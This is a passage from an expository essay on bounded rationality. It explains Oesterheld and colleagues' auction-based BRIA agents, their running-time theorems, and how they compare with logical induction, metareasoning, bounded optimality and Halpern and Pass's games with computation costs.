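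Two kinds of hypothesis are enough to make a BRIA learn this last policy. One recommends the payment and promises exactly its value. Its record is always zero, so it can promise more than the agent's estimate only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the round.

Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, they average 0.5 on the rounds when it tests the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test. After 10,000 tests the record is about +100. The agent must therefore also estimate at least 0.49 from some round on. The same argument works for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, which pushes the estimate towards at least 0.5 even when the payment is 0.3. If a hypothesis promised 0.51 for the digit, its record would fall by about 0.01 per test,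 so the agent could go on rejecting it.

The agent now has to estimate about 0.5 when the payment is 0.3 and 0.6 when the payment is 0.6, and its rewards have to match these estimates on average. It therefore has to take the digit in the first case and the payment in the second, except in a vanishing share of the rounds.

The example generously assumes that the environment can give the digit's value as a reward at once, even though by round 100 that digit is number 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A BRIA learns only from rewards, so the environment has to settle each bet before the next decision, whereas a logical inductor can wait indefinitely for a proof.

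The same reasoning applies to choices whose rewards depend on the agent itself. Suppose the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this round and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice and would prefer whichever option it didn't choose, which is a contradiction. A BRIA covers the hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 0.5, so its reward must be at least 0.5 on average, and it learns to choose the first option almost always. It doesn't need to know what reward the second option would have given, and questions of this kind make logical inductors unreliable for strategic choices.

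### An auction for each decision

To show that BRIAs exist, Oesterheld and colleagues run an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth in a virtual currency and bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

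Suppose three hypotheses make these promises:

| Hypothesis | Promise | Wealth | Bid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 5 | 0.4 |

B wins and pays 0.5. Its wealth rises to 3.5 if the reward is 1 and falls to 2.5 if the reward is 0. A promised the most, but it has little wealth, perhaps because it lost money on earlier promises.

A good hypothesis can also have bad luck, so the auction keeps giving every hypothesis a small allowance. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so each hypothesis's total allowance does too, although the amount paid to all hypotheses in a single round tends to zero.

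These allowances make the auction meet both requirements. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so the total loss from winners' broken promises can't exceed the total allowances. The allowances add up to less than 24 over the first million rounds, so the agent's average overestimate in those rounds is less than 0.000024.

To prove coverage, suppose a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate but stops winning. Its allowances accumulate until it can afford any promise, since no promise exceeds 1. From then on its bid equals its promise, so it must win whenever it promises more than the winning bid. It therefore can't stop winning. By the same argument, its wealth must be below 1 whenever it promises more than the agent's estimate. Since its total allowances keep growing, it must have lost nearly all of that money in tests, so its record falls without limit.

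### How much slower the agent has to be

A program runs in O(g(t)) time if it takes at most a constant times g(t) steps in round t. For example, programs that take 5t² and 300t² steps both run in O(t²) time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove two theorems about the time a BRIA needs.

1. Suppose a program can list the hypotheses, each of them runs in O(g(t)), and g grows at least as fast as the logarithm of t. Then some BRIA that covers them all runs in O(g(t)q(t)). Here q can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, as long as it is itself computable in O(g(t)).
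2. Suppose a BRIA covers *all* hypotheses that run in O(g(t)). If there are infinitely many rounds in which it has at least two options and its estimate is below 1, it cannot run in O(g(t)).

The proof of the first theorem adds hypotheses to the auction very slowly. Only finitely many are active in any round, and the time needed to run them is at most the number of active hypotheses times their largest constant times g(t). That number and the largest constant must grow without limit, but they can grow as slowly as one likes. Finding the highest bid and updating the accounts add little time.

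To prove the second theorem, suppose such an agent runs in O(g(t)). A hypothesis could then run a copy of the agent to compute its choice in advance. In each round with at least two options and an estimate below 1, the hypothesis would promise 1 and recommend an option the agent won't choose. In all other rounds it would promise 0. It would then promise more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, and the agent would never follow its recommendation in those rounds. Promising 0 can't lower its record either, so the agent doesn't cover it. The argument needs both conditions because the hypothesis must have another option to recommend and be able to promise more than the estimate.

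The two theorems leave almost no gap between their bounds on running time. If q(t) is the base-2 logarithm of the base-2 logarithm of t, the extra factor is about 4.3 in round 1,000,000 and about 8.4 in round 10¹⁰⁰. The gap is much wider for logical inductors, because the known lower bound is only slightly more than polynomial, while LIA takes longer than any fixed exponential.

Polynomial time is not of the form O(g(t)), but Oesterheld and colleagues say that their results extend to classes like it. An agent that covers all polynomial-time hypotheses must take more than polynomial time, just as a logical inductor does. But it can run in about t^(log log t) steps if it waits long enough before adding hypotheses that take higher powers of t.

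The small factor leaves the agent time for only a few hypotheses. With a factor of 4.3, in round 1,000,000 it can run four hypotheses that take g(t) steps each, or two that take 2g(t). It could not run ten of the faster kind until about round 10³⁰⁸. The O notation allows a designer to multiply the whole budget by 1,000, but the number of hypotheses would still grow just as slowly. A more useful choice would be q(t) = t. For linear-time hypotheses, the agent would then take about t² steps per round, and in round 1,000,000 it could run a thousand hypotheses that take up to 1,000t steps each. At a billion steps a second, that round would take about 17 minutes, which is slow but far faster than LIA.

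### Why an auction is cheaper than a market

In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2023), Caspar Oesterheld attributed the difference in speed to LIA's search for stable prices. The auction only has to find the largest of a set of numbers. With 20 bids, this takes 19 comparisons, while MarketMaker searches among about 10⁴⁰ possible price lists for 20 statements priced in whole cents.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes the same contrast in economic terms. An auction is enough to sell a single item, such as the right to make the next decision. When buyers want combinations of many goods, the market needs prices that balance all their demands, and finding those prices is often intractable.

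The auction also doesn't have to value open bets in every plausible world, as Budgeter does. The reward settles each bet in the same round, so a hypothesis's wealth is a single number. Removing the open bets probably matters as much as removing the prices, since LIA would still have to solve a satisfiability problem even if it could set prices quickly.

The narrow gap in speed makes BRIAs better models of limited reasoners in one important way. A logical inductor's uncertainty depends on what the traders can predict, not on what the inductor could compute. The theorem about unpredictable rewards for BRIAs requires that the digits be unpredictable within the *agent's* running time. So if an agent runs only a few times slower than its hypotheses, the digits it treats as random are nearly the same as those it lacks the time to predict.

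### What the agent gives up

A BRIA produces one estimate per round, for the option it chooses. It doesn't assign probabilities to statements, so it has no counterpart to the theorem that a logical inductor's prices for φ and "not φ" approach a total of $1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option guarantees a payoff that an efficient program can calculate, the agent earns at least that much on average. This protects it from repeatedly accepting sure losses when it could refuse. They leave open whether a stronger version of the criterion could also imply coherence, as logical induction does.

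Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld, suggested recovering beliefs from decisions by giving the agent a hundred options, one for each percentage, and rewarding accurate answers. Oesterheld replied that this works in theory but gives a weaker result. If a BRIA were asked every day for the most it would pay for a $1 ticket on a coin toss, its share of wrong answers would tend to zero, but it would still give each wrong answer infinitely often, including that it would pay the full dollar. For example, if it answered wrongly only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 1,000 mistakes in the first million days, or 0.1%.

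They continue because the agent can test advice only by following it. LIA can test an unproven trader by giving it a tiny budget, which hardly affects the prices. A BRIA can't follow advice by a tiny amount, so if it tests a hypothesis that recommends something disastrous, it has to do it. This seems a serious drawback wherever a single bad choice is irreversible, although any learner that sees only the results of its own choices faces some version of it.

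Abram Demski, one of the inventors of logical induction, has continued to use it for questions about beliefs, even though BRIAs are faster. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when an agent has no reason to modify its own future behaviour. To relax the assumption of omniscience, they start from logical induction rather than BRIAs. They say it has many desirable properties, including some that help an agent reason about itself, but doesn't give them everything they need. A later research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, combines the two theories, using a BRIA to learn what actions are worth and a logical inductor to supply the probabilities.

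The BRIA criterion guarantees nothing about any given round, because any finite number of bad choices leaves the long-run averages unchanged. As with LIA, finite-time bounds come from the algorithm. Under the allowance of 1/(n × i²), the tenth hypothesis receives only about 0.14 in the first million rounds, and it would need about 10⁴³ rounds to collect a full unit from allowances alone. If the tenth hypothesis gives the best advice, the agent may therefore ignore it for longer than anyone will run the program.

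A more generous allowance, such as 1/(√n × i²), would help. It also meets both conditions, and it gives the tenth hypothesis a full unit after about 2,600 rounds. But the total paid out in the first million rounds rises from less than 24 to about 3,300, and bad hypotheses can waste that money too. Oesterheld described this trade-off in the AXRP interview. How fast the agent learns depends on how soon it gives money to the right hypothesis and how much it spends on testing the others.

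Guarantees that hold only in the limit can also make a slow method look fast. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that an exponential-time learner can be made polynomial-time by postponing its slow computations until enough rounds have passed. The new learner still succeeds in the limit, but perhaps extremely late. They make this point about a different class of learners, but the first BRIA theorem relies on much the same delay. The auction can wait arbitrarily long before adding a hypothesis, whereas a logical inductor can't delay updating its prices this way, because traders would exploit the old ones.

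To exclude such delays, Kosoy and Pathak require a bound on the total shortfall in reward. Each of their hypotheses specifies the environment only partly, through linear constraints on the average outcome of each action, and an adversary chooses the rest. After T rounds, their polynomial-time learner's total reward is at most about √T below what the true hypothesis guarantees, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000, or 0.001 per round. But this result covers only a much narrower class of hypotheses than "everything that runs in O(g(t))", and they prove that several small extensions of this class make the problem NP-hard.

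Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that no theory could say how best to use, for example, ten hours on a particular computer to solve any given problem approximately. They also contrast BRIAs with *bounded optimality*, which requires the best program that a given machine can run. Such programs are hard to find in general, whereas the auction is a general method that behaves reasonably only in the limit.

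### Plans and strategic games

The theory covers only single decisions. If a blue box gives a high reward today but ruins the next thousand rounds, a BRIA learns to take the blue box. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a forum comment written with input from the logician Sam Eisenstat, explains why selling longer plans at auction is difficult. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3 of 15 after heads or 5 after tails. A sensible bidder pays up to 10 for the right to that reward. If the rules force owners to sell to anyone who offers more than they paid, a rival can wait for heads and buy the right for slightly over 10. The first owner then gets about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of about 7.5 for a right that cost 10. Sensible bidders would therefore bid less, and a worse action might win. Without forced sales, a rich bidder can hold on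 to long contracts and keep better hypotheses out.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) uses an approach from older programs called Hayek machines. The agent that bids highest takes the next action, collects any reward and pays its bid to the previous winner. An agent can therefore profit from an action that earns no reward if that action leads to a situation in which others will bid highly. This spreads credit along a chain of actions, but it doesn't extend the BRIA theorems to long-term plans.

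Even the results about single decisions are hard to apply when two BRIAs play against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for almost any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, some pair of BRIAs settles close to it. These outcomes include mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. But the proof constructs two agents that coordinate their choices. Oesterheld said that in his experiments with fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to betray each other.

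### Thinking is still free

A BRIA can partly answer Savage's question about whether a calculation is worth its cost. Suppose the agent competing for the $20 prize for naming a remote digit of π has the option to compute the digit first, and the environment subtracts the cost of computing from the reward. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent learns to compute the digit if this costs $5 and to guess if it costs $19.

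But the agent's accounts leave out the time hypotheses take to reach their recommendations. Two hypotheses that each promise 0.9 can bid the same amount even if one takes ten steps and the other takes a million. The published auction also runs every active hypothesis before selecting a winner, so the agent spends time on the losing bids too.

In Hayek4, an earlier auction program described in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, every agent paid a small tax after each problem in proportion to the computing time it had used, so a slow agent had to earn more than a fast one to keep the same wealth. One could add such a tax to the BRIA auction, but the coverage proof would no longer work as it stands, because a hypothesis could lose its wealth to the tax even if it kept all its promises.

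## Theories that charge a reasoner for its own computation

Savage demanded that a theory take into account the resources that thinking uses. Garrabrant and colleagues include this demand as number 15, *decision rationality*, in their list of desirable properties. A reasoner with this property can concentrate on the statements that matter for a decision and uses only as much computation on them as the decision requires.

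"Logical Induction" acknowledges that its algorithm, LIA, has "no obvious mechanism for steering its deliberations" toward a particular question. For example, someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, might want a logical inductor to work on statements that would imply or refute it.

Andrew Critch helped invent logical induction. Four years later, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no effective estimates of how much computation the reasoner will need for a task. They want upper bounds partly so that people can limit the computing power of AI systems they need to control. They add that nobody has a satisfactory set of axioms for rational thinking with limited computation.

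Other researchers had started from the opposite end. They put a price on computation and mostly took the probabilities for granted.

### The value of a calculation

*Metareasoning* means deciding which computations to carry out and when to stop. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea of treating this as an ordinary decision to two independent proposals from 1968. One came from Good, who wanted to control a chess program's search. He later used "type II rationality" to mean maximising expected utility with the cost of deliberation included. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald extended the idea to whole sequences of computations and used it to play Othello.

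In the earlier choice between a sure 0.6 and a reward equal to an unknown binary digit, an agent that computes nothing should take the 0.6, because the digit is worth only 0.5 on average. If the agent computes the digit first, it collects 1 half the time and takes the 0.6 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. Computing the digit is therefore worthwhile only if the charge for it is less than 0.2.

In general, let μᵢ be the expected reward of option i, given the results so far. The value of one more computation with cost c, if the agent will act straight afterwards, is

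E[max μᵢ after the computation] − max μᵢ now − c.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop computing too soon. Suppose the bet pays 1 only if two unknown binary digits are both 1, and each digit costs 0.04 to compute. Even if the first digit is 1, the bet is worth only 0.5, so computing that digit alone can't change the choice, and the agent takes the 0.6 immediately. A better plan is to compute the first digit, stop if it is 0, and otherwise compute the second. The final choice then pays 0.7 on average and the computing costs 0.06 on average, which leaves 0.64. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy computes whenever the one-step agent does, but the best policy often also computes when the one-step agent stops.

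*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's fuller definition, which calculates the value of a computation by assuming that the agent will continue optimally afterward. The agent acts when no computation has positive value. This definition handles the two digits correctly, but the agent must plan over every possible sequence of results to apply it.

Hay and colleagues also show that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of knowing everything relevant, divided by the cost of one computation. Knowing the digit is worth 0.2, so if each step costs 0.01, the best policy takes at most 20 steps on average. Anyone can calculate this limit in advance, unlike a logical inductor's deadlines, but it doesn't show whether 20 steps are enough to find the digit.

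On a single occasion, the best policy may run far more computations than it does on average. In one example, a familiar option succeeds half the time, and an uncertain one succeeds either one time in three or two times in three. The agent can pay to simulate the uncertain option. At a suitable price, it should continue until successes and failures differ by two. Each pair of simulations has a four in nine chance of producing one success and one failure, which returns the difference to zero. The agent therefore needs 3.6 simulations on average, but no fixed number is always enough. It can even spend more than the decision was worth, because money already spent can't be recovered and the next simulation is still worth its price.

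A BRIA has to follow bad advice to test it, whereas simulating a disastrous move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues took this difference into account when they designed rules for choosing which simulations to run. Their rules did better than a standard method designed for real trials, both on single decisions and in Go.

### The best program for a given machine

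Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that an agent usually has no time to follow type II rationality exactly. Suppose a chess program has a fixed time for each move. Type II rationality requires it to examine the positions that lead to the best choice of move within that time. But working out which positions those are also takes time, and can be harder than choosing the move.

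Russell and Subramanian therefore judge whole programs instead of single deliberations. A program is *bounded-optimal* for a machine M and a set of environments **E** if it is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that M can run,

where V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs the program. The environment keeps changing while the program computes, so this score already includes the cost of thinking. For example, a chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out still loses the game.

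At least one program always meets this standard, because a given computer can hold only finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 of them, and at least one must have the best average result in tournament chess. By contrast, no polynomial-time reasoner can meet the logical induction criterion.

One can also find the best program for very simple machines. Suppose a mail-sorting machine has three methods of reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is always 8 seconds, the slowest method is best. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the reward by c, the best program uses the single method with the highest reward after that deduction. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, the slowest method often doesn't finish, so it averages only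 0.21, while running the 2-second method and then the 5-second one averages 0.25.

For more complicated machines the exact optimum is probably too much to ask. Russell and Subramanian also define an *asymptotic* version, which allows a program some extra speed. A program l meets it if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**) for every program l′ and every n > n₀.

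Here n measures how complex the environment is, V* is the lowest score in any environment of that complexity, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, a faster computer would make up for all the program's flaws, except perhaps in simple environments.

This version makes it possible to build a program that works without a known deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. None of the three methods above fits the first deadline. The program runs the 2-second method for the next two deadlines and the 7-second method for the fourth, which takes 11 seconds in total. On a machine four times as fast, it gets the best answer in 2.75 seconds, long before the original machine could.

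The definition allows k to be any fixed number, and Russell and Subramanian concede that an enormous k would make the result unsatisfying. But if k is four, one can buy a computer four times as fast, whereas nobody can wait long enough for a logical inductor's prices to become reliable.

Bounded optimality has odd consequences for mathematical questions. If Savage's remote digit is a 7, the best program for naming it just prints 7. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, similarly points out that the best answer to one fixed question is the truth, so a theory of uncertainty about mathematics has to cover a set of questions. Even a set may not be enough. Eight megabytes can store about 20 million decimal digits of π, so the best program for questions about the first ten million could look up the answers. It would have no uncertainty, but somebody would have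 had to compute the digits first.

### Games in which thinking has a price

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, study games in which each player chooses a program, and the payoffs can depend on the program's running time, memory or length. In their opening example, a player is asked whether a large odd number is prime. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer wins $1. Under ordinary game theory, the player should work out the answer however large the number is. If computation is deducted from the payoff, the player should do so only when it costs less than the extra $1.

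Some basic results of game theory then fail. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. Suppose the game deducts slightly more from a player's payoff for using a random strategy than for using a fixed one. Every move does equally well against a random opponent, so a player gains by always playing rock, which has the smaller deduction. The other player should then always play paper, which makes scissors better than rock, and so on without end, so this game has no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists again if players choose from a finite set of programs and there is no deduction for randomising.

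A small penalty for using memory can also explain cooperation. In standard game theory, rational players who know how many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma they will play betray each other in every round, yet people often cooperate. Many successful players use *tit for tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. To do better against it, a player has to betray at the end, which requires counting the rounds. In Halpern and Pass's version, a player gets 5 for betraying a cooperative opponent and 3 for cooperating. If rewards lose 10% of their value with each round of delay, the extra 2 from betraying in round 100 is worth less than 0.0001 at the start, so even a very small penalty for counting would outweigh it.

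Computation costs can also give value to facts that seem irrelevant. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, imagine a secret number worth $1,000,000, locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so the usual way of valuing information gives them no value. But they reduce the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, and most people would pay to learn them.

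### Human shortcuts

Cognitive scientists use the same kind of calculation to explain how people think. Their method, *resource-rational analysis*, is to assume that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, and to work out which strategy would be best within those limits. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) describes a person's strategy as a rule for choosing the next computation from their current beliefs. For example, someone looking for a flat might check all the rents first, then look at photographs of only the flats they can afford.

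Halpern and Pass explain several well-known biases, including the tendency to give early evidence too much weight, by assuming that taking in information lowers a reasoner's utility. Suppose a correct guess is worth 1, each piece of evidence points the right way 70% of the time, and reading each piece subtracts 0.03. The majority of three pieces is right about 78% of the time, and the majority of five about 84%, so reading the two extra pieces adds slightly less than it subtracts. Someone who decides in advance how many pieces to read should read three and ignore the rest, however strong the later evidence might be.

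Another bias is the tendency to stay with what one has. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, newly hired professors chose them much more often than those who already had a plan did. Comparing plans takes effort, so a professor with an acceptable plan may have sensibly decided not to look.

Such explanations are too easy to produce. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that charging enough for all other strategies can make any computable strategy optimal. They reply that people do keep strategies they know to be inferior, because changing takes effort. This is true, but unless someone measures the effort independently, the theory could just as easily explain professors who switched plans every year.

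### Deciding how to decide

Working out whether a calculation is worthwhile also takes computation. Suppose the charge for computing the binary digit is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability, and the agent can first estimate which. Without the estimate, the average charge is 0.2, so computing the digit is no better than taking the 0.6. With the estimate, the agent computes the digit only when the charge is 0.1, so it earns 0.7 half the time and 0.6 the other half, an average of 0.65. The estimate is therefore worth making if the charge for it is less than 0.05.

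But calculating that 0.05 also took work, and one could ask whether that work was worth doing, and so on. The title of the economist Barton Lipman's 1991 paper, *How to decide how to decide how to...*, describes this regress. In the example, the amount at stake falls from 0.2 to 0.05 after one step, and an agent could reasonably stop once it is small. However, the stakes need not fall at every step, and checking whether they do would take more computation.

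Several theories avoid the regress by not counting some of the computation. MacFie argues that a theory of uncertainty about mathematics must specify how to trade the quality of beliefs against the computation needed to form them, but then assumes that the person comparing methods of forming beliefs can carry out any analysis they need. MacFie admits that this assumption is false, but defends it on the grounds that modelling the analyst's own uncertainty would start a regress. Halpern and Pass likewise don't count the computation players need to find the best program or calculate probabilities. They think this is appropriate for players with enough experience of the game.

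They also describe an alternative they were exploring. A player would start with a few programs they understand, one of which is "thinking". Running it might produce new programs or better estimates for the old ones, and the player would stop when the available options seemed good enough. This is much closer to what a chess player does. But it would presumably still leave out the computation the player uses to judge whether the options are good enough.

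Bounded optimality ends the regress more convincingly. A program's score reflects all the time it spends thinking, including time spent deciding what to think about. So a program that follows a crude rule, such as "compute for two seconds and then act", can be optimal without calculating whether two seconds is the right length, as long as no other program scores higher.

### The designer's search

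Oesterheld and colleagues object that bounded optimality moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, who has to find the best program and may need far more computation than the agent has. Even if every program were only 40 bits long, there would be about a trillion of them, and testing each for one second would take about 35,000 years.

Like LIA's brute-force work, the designer's search is a very slow computation on which the theory depends. But the designer searches only once and the resulting agent is fast, whereas LIA has to do its slow work every day. Suppose a search for a better mail-sorting program costs $100,000 and the new program saves a tenth of a cent per letter. The search pays for itself after 100 million letters. This defence of the theory only works when the same kind of decision comes up many times, so it doesn't help a person who has one hour to make one unfamiliar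 choice.

Learning can replace part of the search. Russell and Subramanian describe a procedure that learns one decision method for each possible running time from examples, estimates how good each one is, and combines them. If each learned method is within 0.01 of the best, and each estimate is within 0.005 of the truth, the combined program scores at most 0.02 below the optimum. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially as these tolerances shrink. The result covers only agents that run a fixed sequence of methods, and the methods must come from a class that can be learned in this way.

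Oesterheld and colleagues add that the designer may face the same paradoxes as a logically omniscient agent, for example when an option gives a reward of 1 only if the designer builds an agent that refuses it.

The claim that no theory could specify the best use of a given amount of computing time for every problem is stated without proof, but a short argument supports it. The best possible result for a yes-or-no question is the right answer. A computable rule that always gave the right answer for statements of arithmetic would decide which of them are true, and no program can do that. This argument doesn't rule out a theory that does well on average over a known range of problems, which is the aim of both metareasoning and bounded optimality.

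### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

Metareasoning needs accurate probabilities for the results of computations but doesn't provide them, a gap that logical induction might help to fill. The value of 0.2 for computing the digit assumed a 50% chance that the digit was a 1. Suppose an agent wrongly puts this chance at 90%. It expects 0.9 from betting immediately and 0.96 from computing the digit first. If computing costs 0.1, the agent bets immediately and earns only 0.5 on average. With the right probability, it would compute the digit and earn an average of 0.7 after costs.

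The digit isn't random, though, and by the usual laws its probability has to be 0 or 1. Critch and Krueger quote Russell and Wefald's admission in 1991 that, without suitable axioms for limited agents, their results had "only a heuristic basis". Halpern and Pass avoid the problem by allowing "impossible" states, in which a composite number is prime or a program has the wrong running time. This lets a reasoner assign a probability to any unfinished calculation, but it doesn't determine what that probability should be.

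Critch and Krueger criticise this approach for treating the outputs of unfinished computations as if they were random. Logical inductors also assign numbers between 0 and 1 to such outputs, but these prices don't have to obey the laws of probability on any particular day, and the logical induction criterion gives a reason to prefer some prices to others.

A logical inductor could in principle supply everything the value formula needs. It has prices for "the digit is a 1" and for "this program finishes within 10,000 steps", as well as for statements about its own later prices. If φ is the statement that the digit is a 1, and P_n(φ) is its price on day n, then the value of waiting until day m before choosing is

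E_n[max(0.6, P_m(φ))] − max(0.6, P_n(φ)) − cost,

where E_n is the inductor's own expectation on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns not to expect its prices to rise or fall on average. Waiting can still be valuable. If the price will move from 50 cents to either $1 or zero, with equal probability, its average stays at 50 cents, but the choice becomes worth 0.8 instead of 0.6.

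In practice this would defeat the purpose, because LIA would use vastly more computation to produce the prices than the choice justifies. Its prices on day n might also be bad. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate algorithm with limited resources could direct the work and query a partly trained logical inductor about which mathematical facts are likely to be related. Sometimes it would train the inductor further, when it estimated that this was the best use of its time. They call these ideas "purely speculative". The separate algorithm would also need some way to estimate the value of further training.

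Many decisions require much less than this. For the remote digit, the value formula needs only the 50% probability, which a reasoner could get with almost no computation from a record of how earlier digits turned out. A forecaster that kept such records for a few common kinds of calculation would fail the logical induction criterion, but its forecasts might be good enough for deciding which calculations to do.
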